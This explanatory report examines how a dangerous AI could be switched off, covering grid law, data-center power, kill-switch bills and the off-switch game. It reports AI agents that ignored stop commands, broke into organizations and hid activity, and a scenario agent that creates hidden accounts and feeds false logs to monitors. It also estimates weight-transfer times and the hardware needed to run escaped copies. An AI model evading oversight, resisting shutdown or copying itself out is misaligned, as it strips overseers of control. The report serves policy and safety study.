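Some American grid operators and utilities can already disconnect large customers, although the rules are meant to prevent blackouts rather than to stop AI. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, a 2025 law, covers most customers that connect to high-voltage lines after 2025. Before connecting them, utilities must have equipment in place to cut their power during electricity shortages severe enough to require outages.

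At an earlier stage of an emergency, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, can order large customers with enough backup power to run their generators or use less electricity. A data center that runs its generators relieves the grid while its models keep running. The law also created a voluntary program that gives at least 24 hours' notice. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that the notice matters because data centers contain sensitive equipment worth billions of dollars.

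Texas regulators gave one developer much less time to disconnect. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* describes their July 2026 order for a 260-megawatt AI data center planned in partnership with Google beside a wind farm. The data center must disconnect fully from the grid within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction. The developer objected that such fast shutdowns could damage servers and destroy data. The regulators replied that the developer had accepted this commercial risk in return for a faster connection.

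The wider site also has 933 megawatts of off-grid gas turbines under construction. This phase of the project does not use them, but a data center with such turbines could obey the order and keep computing. The 30-minute rule makes data centers easier to disconnect, but White & Case suggests it might also encourage developers to build more energy storage and independent power systems. Disconnecting a data center would then be less likely to stop its computing.

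The grid operator PJM wanted to be able to disconnect new large customers first in a power shortage if they had not arranged enough new generation. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected the proposal in October 2026 because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). States will decide who loses power first, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. PJM can still keep a register of large users, which would at least help it find them in an emergency.

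During Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, the Department of Energy used its emergency powers to let grid operators, as a last resort, order data centers and other large customers to run on their backup generators instead of the grid. The Texas order covered January 24 to 27 and exempted generators needed for critical purposes such as defense, according to Click2Houston's *US Department of Energy issues emergency order for backup resources* (2026). The order for the grid operator PJM began on January 26 and, after an extension, ran until February 2, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026).

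The department estimated that the country had 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation. *Over a million people are losing power during a freezing snowstorm* (Luke and Harrison, 2026) explains that these generators normally supply only their own sites. Running them helps the grid because the data centers then draw less power from it. To stop an AI, an order would also have to keep the generators off. Whether anyone has the legal authority to give such an order is a separate question.

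### Power plants on site

Companies are also building data centers with their own power plants, mostly to avoid waiting years for a grid connection. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* cites a count of 59 data centers, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts, where companies plan to generate power on site. Another count lists 12 projects, totaling 10.6 gigawatts, that would rely mainly on their own power. Many of these projects may never be built.

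A utility cannot cut power to a data center that is not connected to the grid. If a site has both a grid connection and a gas plant, people have to cut off both and then shut down the diesel generators. When the gas turbines at one off-grid data center in Virginia failed for 24 hours, the site ran on diesel.

An on-site gas plant makes cutting grid power a less effective way to stop a data center, but the data center can still be stopped. The plant needs a pipeline, and closing a valve can stop its turbines unless the site stores fuel. The pipeline also needs permission, and New Mexico's top land official rejected one for a planned 2.5-gigawatt campus that is part of Stargate, a project of OpenAI and Oracle. On-site power can also be unreliable. Another Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, reportedly went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment.

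### Five ways to stop a model at one site

People with access to a data center can act on the software, the network or the power. The times below are typical estimates that assume the equipment works and the right people are available.

| Method | Speed | Who must act | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the process | Seconds to minutes | An administrator, who can work remotely | Weights, saved work and working hardware |
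| Revoke its access | Seconds to about an hour per account | The manager of each account, who can work remotely | The running model and programs it left elsewhere |
| Disconnect the network | Seconds to minutes | A network engineer, or a technician at the cables | The running model and its connections inside the site |
| Emergency power-off | Less than a second once pressed | A person at the button | Stored weights and equipment in other rooms |
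| Cut the grid | Seconds for the grid, up to days for the computers | The utility's control room or a field crew | Everything, until the backup power runs out |

Ending the process does the least damage. A large model runs as many programs across many machines, and scheduling software often restarts programs that crash, so an administrator has to tell the scheduler to stop the whole job. Software can also reduce a site's computing quickly. OpenAI's 3.2-gigawatt contract for a planned campus in Georgia includes 1,000 megawatts of demand that the company can reduce when the grid needs help, and automated systems of this kind can act in under a minute, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI introduces program to reduce AI data center energy demand*. Both methods work only if the software still carries out administrators' commands.

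Revoking access means canceling the passwords and digital keys that let a model use other systems. Some keys stay valid until they expire, and if an agent has accounts at many companies, its access to each may have to be canceled separately.

Disconnecting the network cuts a model off from every outside system at once, but it can also cut off the people trying to regain control. In October 2021, a faulty maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centers from the internet for about six hours. Engineers could not reach the equipment remotely, and getting through the buildings' physical security took extra time. People trying to stop a model would therefore do better to end its process before cutting the network, unless the model is causing damage too quickly to wait.

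An emergency power-off button disconnects a room from the grid, the batteries and the generators at once. Not every data center has one, a large campus may need many, and somebody has to be there to press them. Someone far away can cut the grid power, but at a site like the one with 1.3 million liters of diesel, the generators could still be running the model two days later.

### What a loss of power leaves behind

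When the chips lose power, the model stops almost immediately. The memory attached to the chips needs electricity to hold its contents, so the working copy of the weights disappears, along with any unsaved work. The copy on the site's storage drives survives because they keep their data without power.

A power cut during training usually destroys only the work done since the last save. Developers save the model's weights regularly because interruptions are common, as they were in Meta's Llama 3 training run.

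Once the machines are working again, loading a model is quick. Reading a two-terabyte file of weights at 5 gigabytes per second takes less than seven minutes. To keep the model from running again, people would have to keep the power off, control who can restart the machines, or erase or remove the drives.

The model's work may also continue at another site. Companies that serve a model from several data centers use software that checks every few seconds whether each one is responding. If one stops, the software automatically sends new requests to the others. This only works if another site already has the model's weights and enough spare chips. An agent can resume a half-finished task at another site if its software saved the necessary records outside the one that failed.

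### Drone strikes in the Gulf

AWS confirmed that drones had struck two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The outage began on March 1, 2026, during Iran's attacks on the region. One strike started a fire, and the fire department shut off the building's power and its generators, according to Cyber Security News' *AWS Middle East (UAE) Region Hit by Drone Strikes, 109 Services Disrupted*. AWS then needed permission to restore the power, as Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* reports.

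The firefighters cut the backup supply as well as the grid supply, which a utility alone could not do. They had an obvious reason to act and people at the site. Both might be missing if the danger were a model whose behavior looked normal from outside the building.

The outage disrupted more than 109 services, and thousands of businesses spent days trying to move their work. AWS divides its UAE region into three zones so that services can survive the loss of one. According to Nation Thailand, two zones were still badly impaired two days after the first strike, while the third was working normally apart from indirect effects on some services. Customers who had spread their work widely enough could keep it running, but many had evidently not prepared for their work to move automatically.

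The damage made recovery slow. Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* (2026) lists structural damage, broken power equipment and water damage from firefighting. Later that month, drone activity disrupted AWS in Bahrain again, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026). Attacking a data center can stop its computers, but it endangers people and destroys equipment that a deliberate shutdown would leave intact.

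### A fire in South Korea

On September 26, 2025, a lithium-ion battery started a fire at the South Korean government's data center in Daejeon while workers were replacing batteries. The Korea Times (2025) reports that the fire destroyed 384 batteries and took firefighters nearly 22 hours to put out completely. The outage took down 647 government systems, including 436 public services.

The fire directly damaged only 96 of those systems. Staff shut down the other 551 as a precaution, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems (Comprehensive)*.

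Restarting them took far longer. By October 23, the government had restored 450 of 709 systems (a revised total), according to W.Media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025). If the count of 96 damaged systems was right, more than 160 undamaged ones were still offline almost four weeks after the fire. Undamaged systems may have depended on damaged ones or on shared equipment, so we can't infer from these figures how long it would take to restart systems after an orderly shutdown.

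The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports that only 28 of the 647 systems had a standby server at another site, and none of the 96 destroyed systems did. A company that sells access to an AI model has a strong reason to prepare better. Standby servers elsewhere would reduce the harm to its customers, but they would also make the model harder to stop by shutting one site. If the building also handles medical records or bank payments, the people deciding whether to cut its power have to consider those services too.

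## Would a dangerous AI be switched off in time?

Every way of stopping a data center, from ending a program to cutting the grid supply, starts with a person who decides to do it. Someone has to notice the problem, be willing to stop the system and have the authority to do so, and the system must not prevent them. All of this also has to happen quickly. A shutdown comes in time only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to get authority + time to carry it out < time until serious harm

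People can switch off a misbehaving AI in time on a small scale. In early 2026, an AI agent began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure that AI agents behave as intended. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent kept going despite her repeated instructions to stop, so she cut it off by hand. Yue was watching the agent, wanted to keep her emails and needed nobody's permission to stop it. An AI company, however, may have thousands of agents running at once, with nobody watching most of them.

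### How long it takes to notice

OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, from July 11 to 13, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, but OpenAI did not identify the agents as its own and move to contain them until July 20. The next day, it told the public that the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026). Even a perfect off switch at OpenAI would not have helped between July 16 and July 20, because the company had not yet connected the attack with its own agents.

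The agents left plenty of evidence. METR, which investigated the attack, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. Spread evenly over the three days of the attack, that is about 16 a minute, far more than a person could read. Another AI model could read them all, but people would then have to trust its reports.

Other incidents took longer to come to light. On June 18, an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later, and told Australia on September 10, twelve weeks after the incident. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during tests dating back to April.

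A week is a long delay given how fast current systems work. A single agent working at GPT-6.2 Astra's typical pace on AISI's hardest simulated network could get through ten such networks in a week, one after another. The true delays may also be longer than these cases suggest, since the list can't include undiscovered incidents. But both companies tightened their controls after the summer, so they might notice the next incident sooner.

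Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a much more capable AI to be harder to catch. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, on their book's website, they argue that such an AI would have a strong reason to hide its plans until it could escape human control. The incidents of 2026 show that people can miss an AI's activity for weeks even when it leaves extensive records. But the incidents can't settle whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right, because the AIs involved were not smarter than the people looking for them.

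### Would a company stop its own system?

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that companies would act on any signs of danger they noticed, because companies are reluctant to turn off their sources of revenue. Developers who saw models planning to steal their own weights found reasons to dismiss each case, for example that the model was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was unrealistic.

Events in 2026 partly contradict this. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28 (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August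 2026).

OpenAI went further in September, after more incidents. It said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and stop running them with tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that the company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

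A company that dismissed every warning would not have done these things. But the narrower claim about revenue has hardly been tested. Training and testing cost money rather than earn it, and shelving a release gives up only future sales. Withdrawing a model that customers already pay for and rely on would be much harder. OpenAI's September pause may have come closest to testing the claim, because it covered running the models as well as training them, although press reports described it mainly as a pause in training.

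In *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, Steve Newman, a software engineer who co-founded the company behind what became Google Docs, asked why people delay emergency decisions. He wrote it soon after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board had the authority to remove Altman, but under pressure it took him back within days. Newman expects anyone who shuts down a valuable AI system to face similar pressure.

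He compares this with other emergencies. As Hurricane Katrina approached New Orleans in 2005, the mayor resisted calls for a mandatory evacuation until the day before the storm arrived, and more than 70,000 people could not get out. In 2022, NASA managers left the Artemis I rocket on its launch pad because moving it would delay the mission, and they kept hoping for a better forecast until it was too late to move it. Someone who acts early may never be able to prove that it was necessary. If NASA had postponed the *Challenger* launch in 1986, there would have been no explosion to show that the cold was dangerous.

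Newman also points out that a shutdown harms particular people, such as shareholders and customers, while its benefits are spread across everyone. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If C is the cost of a shutdown and H the harm it would prevent, shutting down is worthwhile for society once the probability of that harm exceeds C/H. A company that would bear only a share s of the harm has a higher threshold:

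p > C/(sH)

Suppose a shutdown costs the company $100 million and the disaster would cost the world $100 billion. Society should want a shutdown when the risk passes 0.1 percent. If the company would pay for only 1 percent of the damage, it has a financial reason to wait until the risk reaches 10 percent. Lawsuits can narrow this gap. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

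An AI system becomes harder to switch off as more people depend on it. If a hospital has built its records system around a model, a shutdown would harm both the hospital and its patients, so they have good reason to oppose it. Emotional attachment can also lead people to oppose a shutdown, as it did when users demanded GPT-4o back. This opposition grows as a product succeeds, even if nobody designed the AI to resist shutdown.

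One reader of Newman's essay drew the opposite lesson from the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman. In the reader's view, many people supported the dismissal at first and turned against it only when the board gave no convincing reason, so a shutdown backed by good evidence might hold. The objection is fair. Newman's examples are also all failures, although officials evacuate cities and postpone launches fairly often, and people soon forget the cases that went well. But a shutdown would then depend on clear evidence, and in 2026 companies took days or weeks even to find out what had happened.

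Newman would give the decision to an independent official, like the range safety officer who destroys a rocket that veers off course. He also recommends setting the criteria in advance and rehearsing the shutdown. Those criteria would be difficult to set. A range safety officer can compare the rocket's position with limits that engineers have drawn on a map, but nobody has equivalent limits for an AI's behavior. An official might have to decide whether an odd request for more computers was a bug, a customer's instruction or the start of something dangerous.

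Rehearsal would also help operators work out what to switch off. When Newman wrote, both OpenAI and Microsoft ran GPT-4, through several products and in data centers around the world. He guessed that a complete shutdown might involve dozens of separate systems, some experimental and missing from any central list. Even a simple shutdown can be reversed by mistake. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay 16 hours after release because users had taught it to post offensive messages, but the company put it back online a week later.

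### Who has the authority?

A company can stop its own model without asking anyone. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that if the company refuses or can't, American officials have no quick and lawful way to cut the power. Jeff Colgan, a political scientist at Brown University, led the study. It covers loss of control, defined as when human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. The definition excludes deliberate misuse and ordinary breakdowns, because in those cases officials can order an owner to act.

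Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in six steps. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Step | Action | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the problem | The developer or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect the system voluntarily and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The system has accounts that nobody knows about |
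| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies already run on computers outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | The data center's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and shared data centers | Officials must reach many companies without missing any connection, using unsuitable or untested legal powers |
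| 6 | Cut the grid supply | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the system uses computers abroad |

They illustrate the ladder with a fictional medium-sized company that licenses a leading model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations, and runs the resulting agent on rented computers in a shared data center. The license limits what the company may build and sell, but it gives the original developer no control over the agent or its hardware, so the developer can't shut the agent down (step 3).

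Over several weeks, the agent gains access to a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates more accounts for itself under the company's verified billing, so nobody has a complete list of what to cancel (step 2). It starts collecting payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the people trying to stop it. Throughout, it sends the company false logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing unusual (step 1).

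The remaining options are to shut off the facility, the network or the grid power. Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to get a shutdown would then be a court order requiring the data center's operator to act, which would not be immediate. They call cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop". Officials might not know where the agent was running, since many small sites could run an agent that only a few large ones could have produced. Even if officials found it, backup power could keep it going.

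Some of this authority exists for other purposes. The Texas rules, for example, are meant to protect the electricity supply. An official who used such a rule against an AI system would probably face a legal challenge, and a utility might refuse an order it considered unlawful.

Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderately dangerous system. They expect that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilization, so their conclusion applies to cases serious enough for officials to want a shutdown but not serious enough for them to ignore the law. It also concerns only American authority over sites in the United States, and only agents that can't quickly move elsewhere.

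The middle range matters because a system could pass through it on the way to something worse. Colgan and colleagues list four ways the earlier steps could fail: the developer is unwilling, the developer is unable, the system has turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it, or nobody can agree quickly enough that control has been lost. If each had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, all four would happen together only once in 10,000 cases. But as with the cannery's safety devices, a single cause could produce all the failures. A capable system could deceive or threaten the people who decide, or take over the computers that would carry out their order.

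### Kill switch laws

Three American proposals since July 2026 would require companies to prepare a kill switch, a way to stop an AI system quickly. None is in force yet. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the most detailed one, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), in the House of Representatives on July 23.

The bill would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offering them to others earned at least $500 million from them in a year. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, these companies would need ways to refuse new requests, block users, reduce a system's computing power, disable particular abilities and shut the whole system down. They might also have to move services that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version, which would partly address the problem of dependence.

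Under the bill, the secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order after certain incidents, such as a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring, or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights. Unintended behavior that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage would also count. The order would have to be proportionate, so it might begin with slowing the system down or limiting access. The company would carry it out, because the bill gives officials no direct access to company servers.

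A company that defies an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That is far more than the sales it would lose by shutting down a system that earns $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. But the maximum fine adds up to $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earns more than that from one system would lose more revenue by shutting it down than it would pay in fines. It would still risk lawsuits, damage to its reputation and further government action.

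The coverage rules leave larger gaps. An incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing, and the company must offer the system to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack might not have qualified, because it began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. The medium-sized company in the Brown scenario would probably earn too little from its agent for the bill to apply. The original developer might meet the revenue test but would have no control over the agent. More broadly, Colgan and colleagues say that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system rather than how anyone would do it.

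Other critics think the bill would do too much. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly against a cyberattack (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). He also expects companies to settle for the legal minimum instead of competing to be safer. His first point is consistent with the delays at Hugging Face, where OpenAI did not identify its agents until at least a week after the attack. That point is a weaker objection to making companies build the switch, because they could use it themselves without waiting for an order.

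As of November 26, 2026, the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, the bill's supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in advanced AI models sold in the United States but leave the decision to use it with the companies. On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can stop. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. He worried that the requirement might apply to search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to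 study the risks. Kennedy replied that another study could cause more delay. Paul's objection stopped the fast procedure, but the Senate could still take up the bill in the ordinary way.

California has moved further toward a shutdown power but does not have one yet. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required some developers to be able to shut down their models completely. In September 2026, citing AI agents that had worked to defeat security measures, he signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which did not require a kill switch. The order gave officials and outside experts until November 16 to recommend changes to the law, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

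UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a recommendation that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Colgan and colleagues worry about the reverse order of events, in which officials must persuade a court before a shutdown. Under the California proposal, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

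Under the proposal, companies would also prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, and independent specialists would regularly test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself elsewhere. But state officials accept that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The officials also want companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The shorter deadline would make a company report sooner once it knows about an incident, but in the Medicare case more than half of the delay came before OpenAI knew.

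*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents all of this as recommendations, which need legislation to take effect. State legislators can introduce bills from December 7.

### Would the system allow it?

An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't pursue the goal while it is off. This requires no fear of death or wish to survive. In some experiments, current language models have resisted shutdown.

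*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when an AI would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the model, an AI is considering an action and wants to do what is good for a person, but isn't sure what that is. The action's value to the person, U, is positive if the action helps and negative if it harms. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the AI off.

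Acting at once has an average value of E[U], and switching off has a value of 0. A person who knows U and chooses well will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. Deferring to that person is therefore worth U or 0, whichever is larger, and on average:

E[max(U,0)] ≥ max(E[U],0)

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U,0) is never less than 0 or U, so its average is never less than 0 or the average of U. An AI with this goal therefore can't lose by letting a perfect judge decide.

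Suppose that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. The two choices are worth:

acting at once = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

deferring = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The person's judgment is worth 4 to the AI because it prevents the harmful actions and loses none of the good ones. Real people make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth:

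0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

This falls to 2 when e is 0.4, so the AI does better by acting on its own if the person errs more than 40 percent of the time, which is how often the AI would be wrong if it always acted. More generally, if the action is good with probability p, and p is at least one half, deferring is better only while e is less than 1 − p. An AI that is 99 percent sure its action is good should defer only to a person who is wrong less than 1 percent of the time.

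Confidence therefore removes the AI's incentive to defer to people, even when that confidence is mistaken. An AI that is 99 percent sure but wrong will ignore the person when it most needs correction. Learning can have the same effect, because an AI that has learned a lot about what people want has less reason to ask, which is fine if it has learned correctly. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that if programmers make a mistake in how an AI represents human values, it may have no incentive to obey a shutdown command.

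If waiting for a person to decide lowers the payoff in the example by more than 4, the AI does better by acting at once, even if the person's judgment is perfect. In a fast cyberattack or a stock trade, the loss from waiting ten minutes for a person to understand a proposal may exceed the value of their advice.

A deeper objection is that the AI in the game already wants what is good for the person. If it instead got 10 whenever it completed the action, whatever happened to the person, acting at once would be worth 10. Deferring to the perfect judge would be worth only 6, because the judge would stop the action 40 percent of the time. The judge who made deferring worthwhile for the first AI would therefore give this one a reason not to defer. Nobody currently knows how to make sure that a trained model has the first kind of goal.

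An AI with the wrong goal might still leave the switch alone if it could control what the person believed. If it could always convince the person that the action was good, deferring would be worth 10 again, as much as acting without permission. The agent in the Brown scenario does something similar with its false logs. A system that never interferes with its off switch may therefore be safe, or it may be able to mislead the people who would use the switch.

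Carey concluded that researchers should look for systems that obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, such as one small component working correctly, rather than systems that depend on the AI's whole understanding of human values. Engineers can check a small component much more thoroughly than a model with billions of weights. A hardwired emergency stop is an extreme example of this approach, but it stops only one machine.

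## What is left if copies run in many places?

A hardwired stop button works because the machine it stops is in one place. Copies of a model can run wherever there are suitable computers. The developer can stop them all if they are only in data centers it uses, but couldn't do so if any had spread to computers it doesn't control.

### What a copy needs

Take a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, which makes a file of one terabyte. The time to send it to another computer is:

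t = 8S/R

S is the size of the file in bytes, the 8 converts bytes to bits, and R is the speed of the connection in bits per second. At 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a server, the transfer takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second would need more than four and a half days. A developer can slow theft by limiting how much data its servers send out. With a limit of 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take about nine days, although some of the incidents of 2026 took longer than that to come to light.

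Running the copy is harder than sending it. The copy runs at a useful speed only if the whole file fits in the chips' own fast memory. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, has 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill 13 of them. A server with eight of the newer H200s, which have 141 gigabytes each, can hold the file and still have about 130 gigabytes free for the text the model is working on. The server draws around 10 kilowatts, about as much as a few electric ovens, so its electricity use would not stand out in an office building.

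A copy can run on less hardware, with some loss of accuracy or speed. Rounding each weight to half a byte halves the file, which then fits on seven H100s, but makes the model somewhat less accurate. A computer with too little memory could read the weights from a drive, but at 5 gigabytes per second, reading the full-size file takes 200 seconds, and a model that used every weight would need that long for each piece of a word. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights each time, so they would be faster, though still far too slow for most work. An AI could also spread a copy over 63 gaming cards in different homes, each with 16 gigabytes of memory. If passing the calculation from one home to the next took 30 milliseconds, each piece would take about two seconds.

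In controlled tests, some AI agents have already copied a model to another computer and started it there. To keep running, an escaped copy would have to pay for hardware or steal the use of it. If an H200 GPU rents for $3 an hour, a server with eight of them costs $24 an hour, and the $100,000 that Andon Labs gave Luna would pay for less than six months.

### How much suitable hardware exists

Epoch AI measures the world's AI hardware in H100-equivalents. Its *AI Chip Sales* defines one unit as the peak calculating speed of one H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. Chipmakers had sold about 20.2 million units through 2025, according to *Largest AI Data Center*. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the total. The central estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) add up to about 6.1 million units used by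 five leading developers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 units into China, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The table shows how many copies of the trillion-weight model this hardware could hold, at 13 H100s per copy. The rows overlap.

| Hardware at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Copies it could hold |
|---|---|---|
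| All AI chips sold | 20.2 million | 1.6 million |
| Chips that five leading developers used | 6.1 million | 470,000 |
| Chips outside the five largest owners | 5.9 million | 450,000 |
| Chips smuggled into China | 660,000 | 51,000 |

These numbers are rough because the unit measures speed rather than memory. They also understate the work the copies could do, since one copy can handle many tasks at once. An AI that got hold of a thousandth of the world's AI chips could run about 1,500 copies. The limit is therefore whether an AI could use some of those chips without their owners noticing or objecting, not how many chips exist.

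Ownership of AI chips is concentrated, which helps people who want to stop an AI. Five companies could switch off most of the world's AI chips, and most of those chips are in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the American share of the computing power installed since 2022 at 72 percent and China's at about 10 percent. Epoch AI expects the top developers to take up a much larger share within a few years, which would leave a smaller share to less well-known users. But the owner of a chip often isn't its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware, as do thousands of smaller customers, and a cloud company may know little about what a customer's programs do.

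Small sites are much harder to find than large ones. By March 2026, Epoch AI's public map of data centers covered only 26 percent of the world's AI computing power, although it probably included most of the biggest sites. Chipmakers and governments have better records, but smuggling shows that these have gaps too. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia's checks found servers containing about 86,000. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said his company "counted every one" of the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. If 50,000 chips were missing, they would fill more than 6,000 eight-chip servers.

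The smugglers' success shows that people can hide tens of thousands of chips from the company that made them. Smugglers have paying customers and people to unload the boxes, so an AI acting alone might not be able to do the same.

### Models that nobody can recall

An AI has to steal a closed model's weights before it can spread them, but open-weight models are already on many computers whose owners downloaded them legally. The developer can take down the download page and change the license, but it can't delete files from other people's drives. If every leading company shut down all its own models, people could keep running the open-weight models they had downloaded.

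How much this weakens a shutdown depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average gap at about three months. Peter Haigh's forecast that they will catch up in hacking during 2027 implies a gap of a few months to more than a year. On either estimate, a company that stops a dangerous model gains time, but others will have access to equally capable models before long.

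Large open-weight models need the same hardware as closed ones, so a government could order cloud companies not to run a particular model. The order would also stop honest users who run that model in the cloud. A hospital's copy and a criminal's copy may have identical weights and differ only in their instructions and tools, so a search for the file would find both. The order would not affect copies running on a server in a private building.

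### Three last resorts

The physical scientist Michael Vermeer studied what could be done if dangerous copies of an AI were already running all over the world. He told Vox that he did this because "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". His *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), published by the research organization RAND, considers three measures that the United States might be able to take alone, quickly and with worldwide effect. He assumes that the AI threatens human survival or the continuity of the US government, and that it can keep running without human maintenance. He leaves out more local measures, such as cutting the power to data centers, so his conclusions don't apply to them.

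**A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear weapon that explodes in space creates a very brief, strong electric field at ground level. The field produces a voltage in anything that conducts electricity, roughly in proportion to its length:

V = E × L

At the highest field strength, about 50,000 volts per meter, a wire one centimeter long picks up 500 volts, which could destroy small components connected to it. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field about tenfold, so the same wire would pick up 50 volts. Modern electronics also have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded, and nobody can find out how well without setting off a real pulse.

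A single explosion produces a field near the maximum over only about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out in time so that the atmosphere could recover between them.

The pulse would also damage power grids and telephone networks that people would need in order to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might mistake it for the start of a nuclear war and strike back. Vermeer concludes that using a pulse may not be a viable option. Officials would have to damage whole continents unless they knew where the copies were, in which case they could cut the power there instead.

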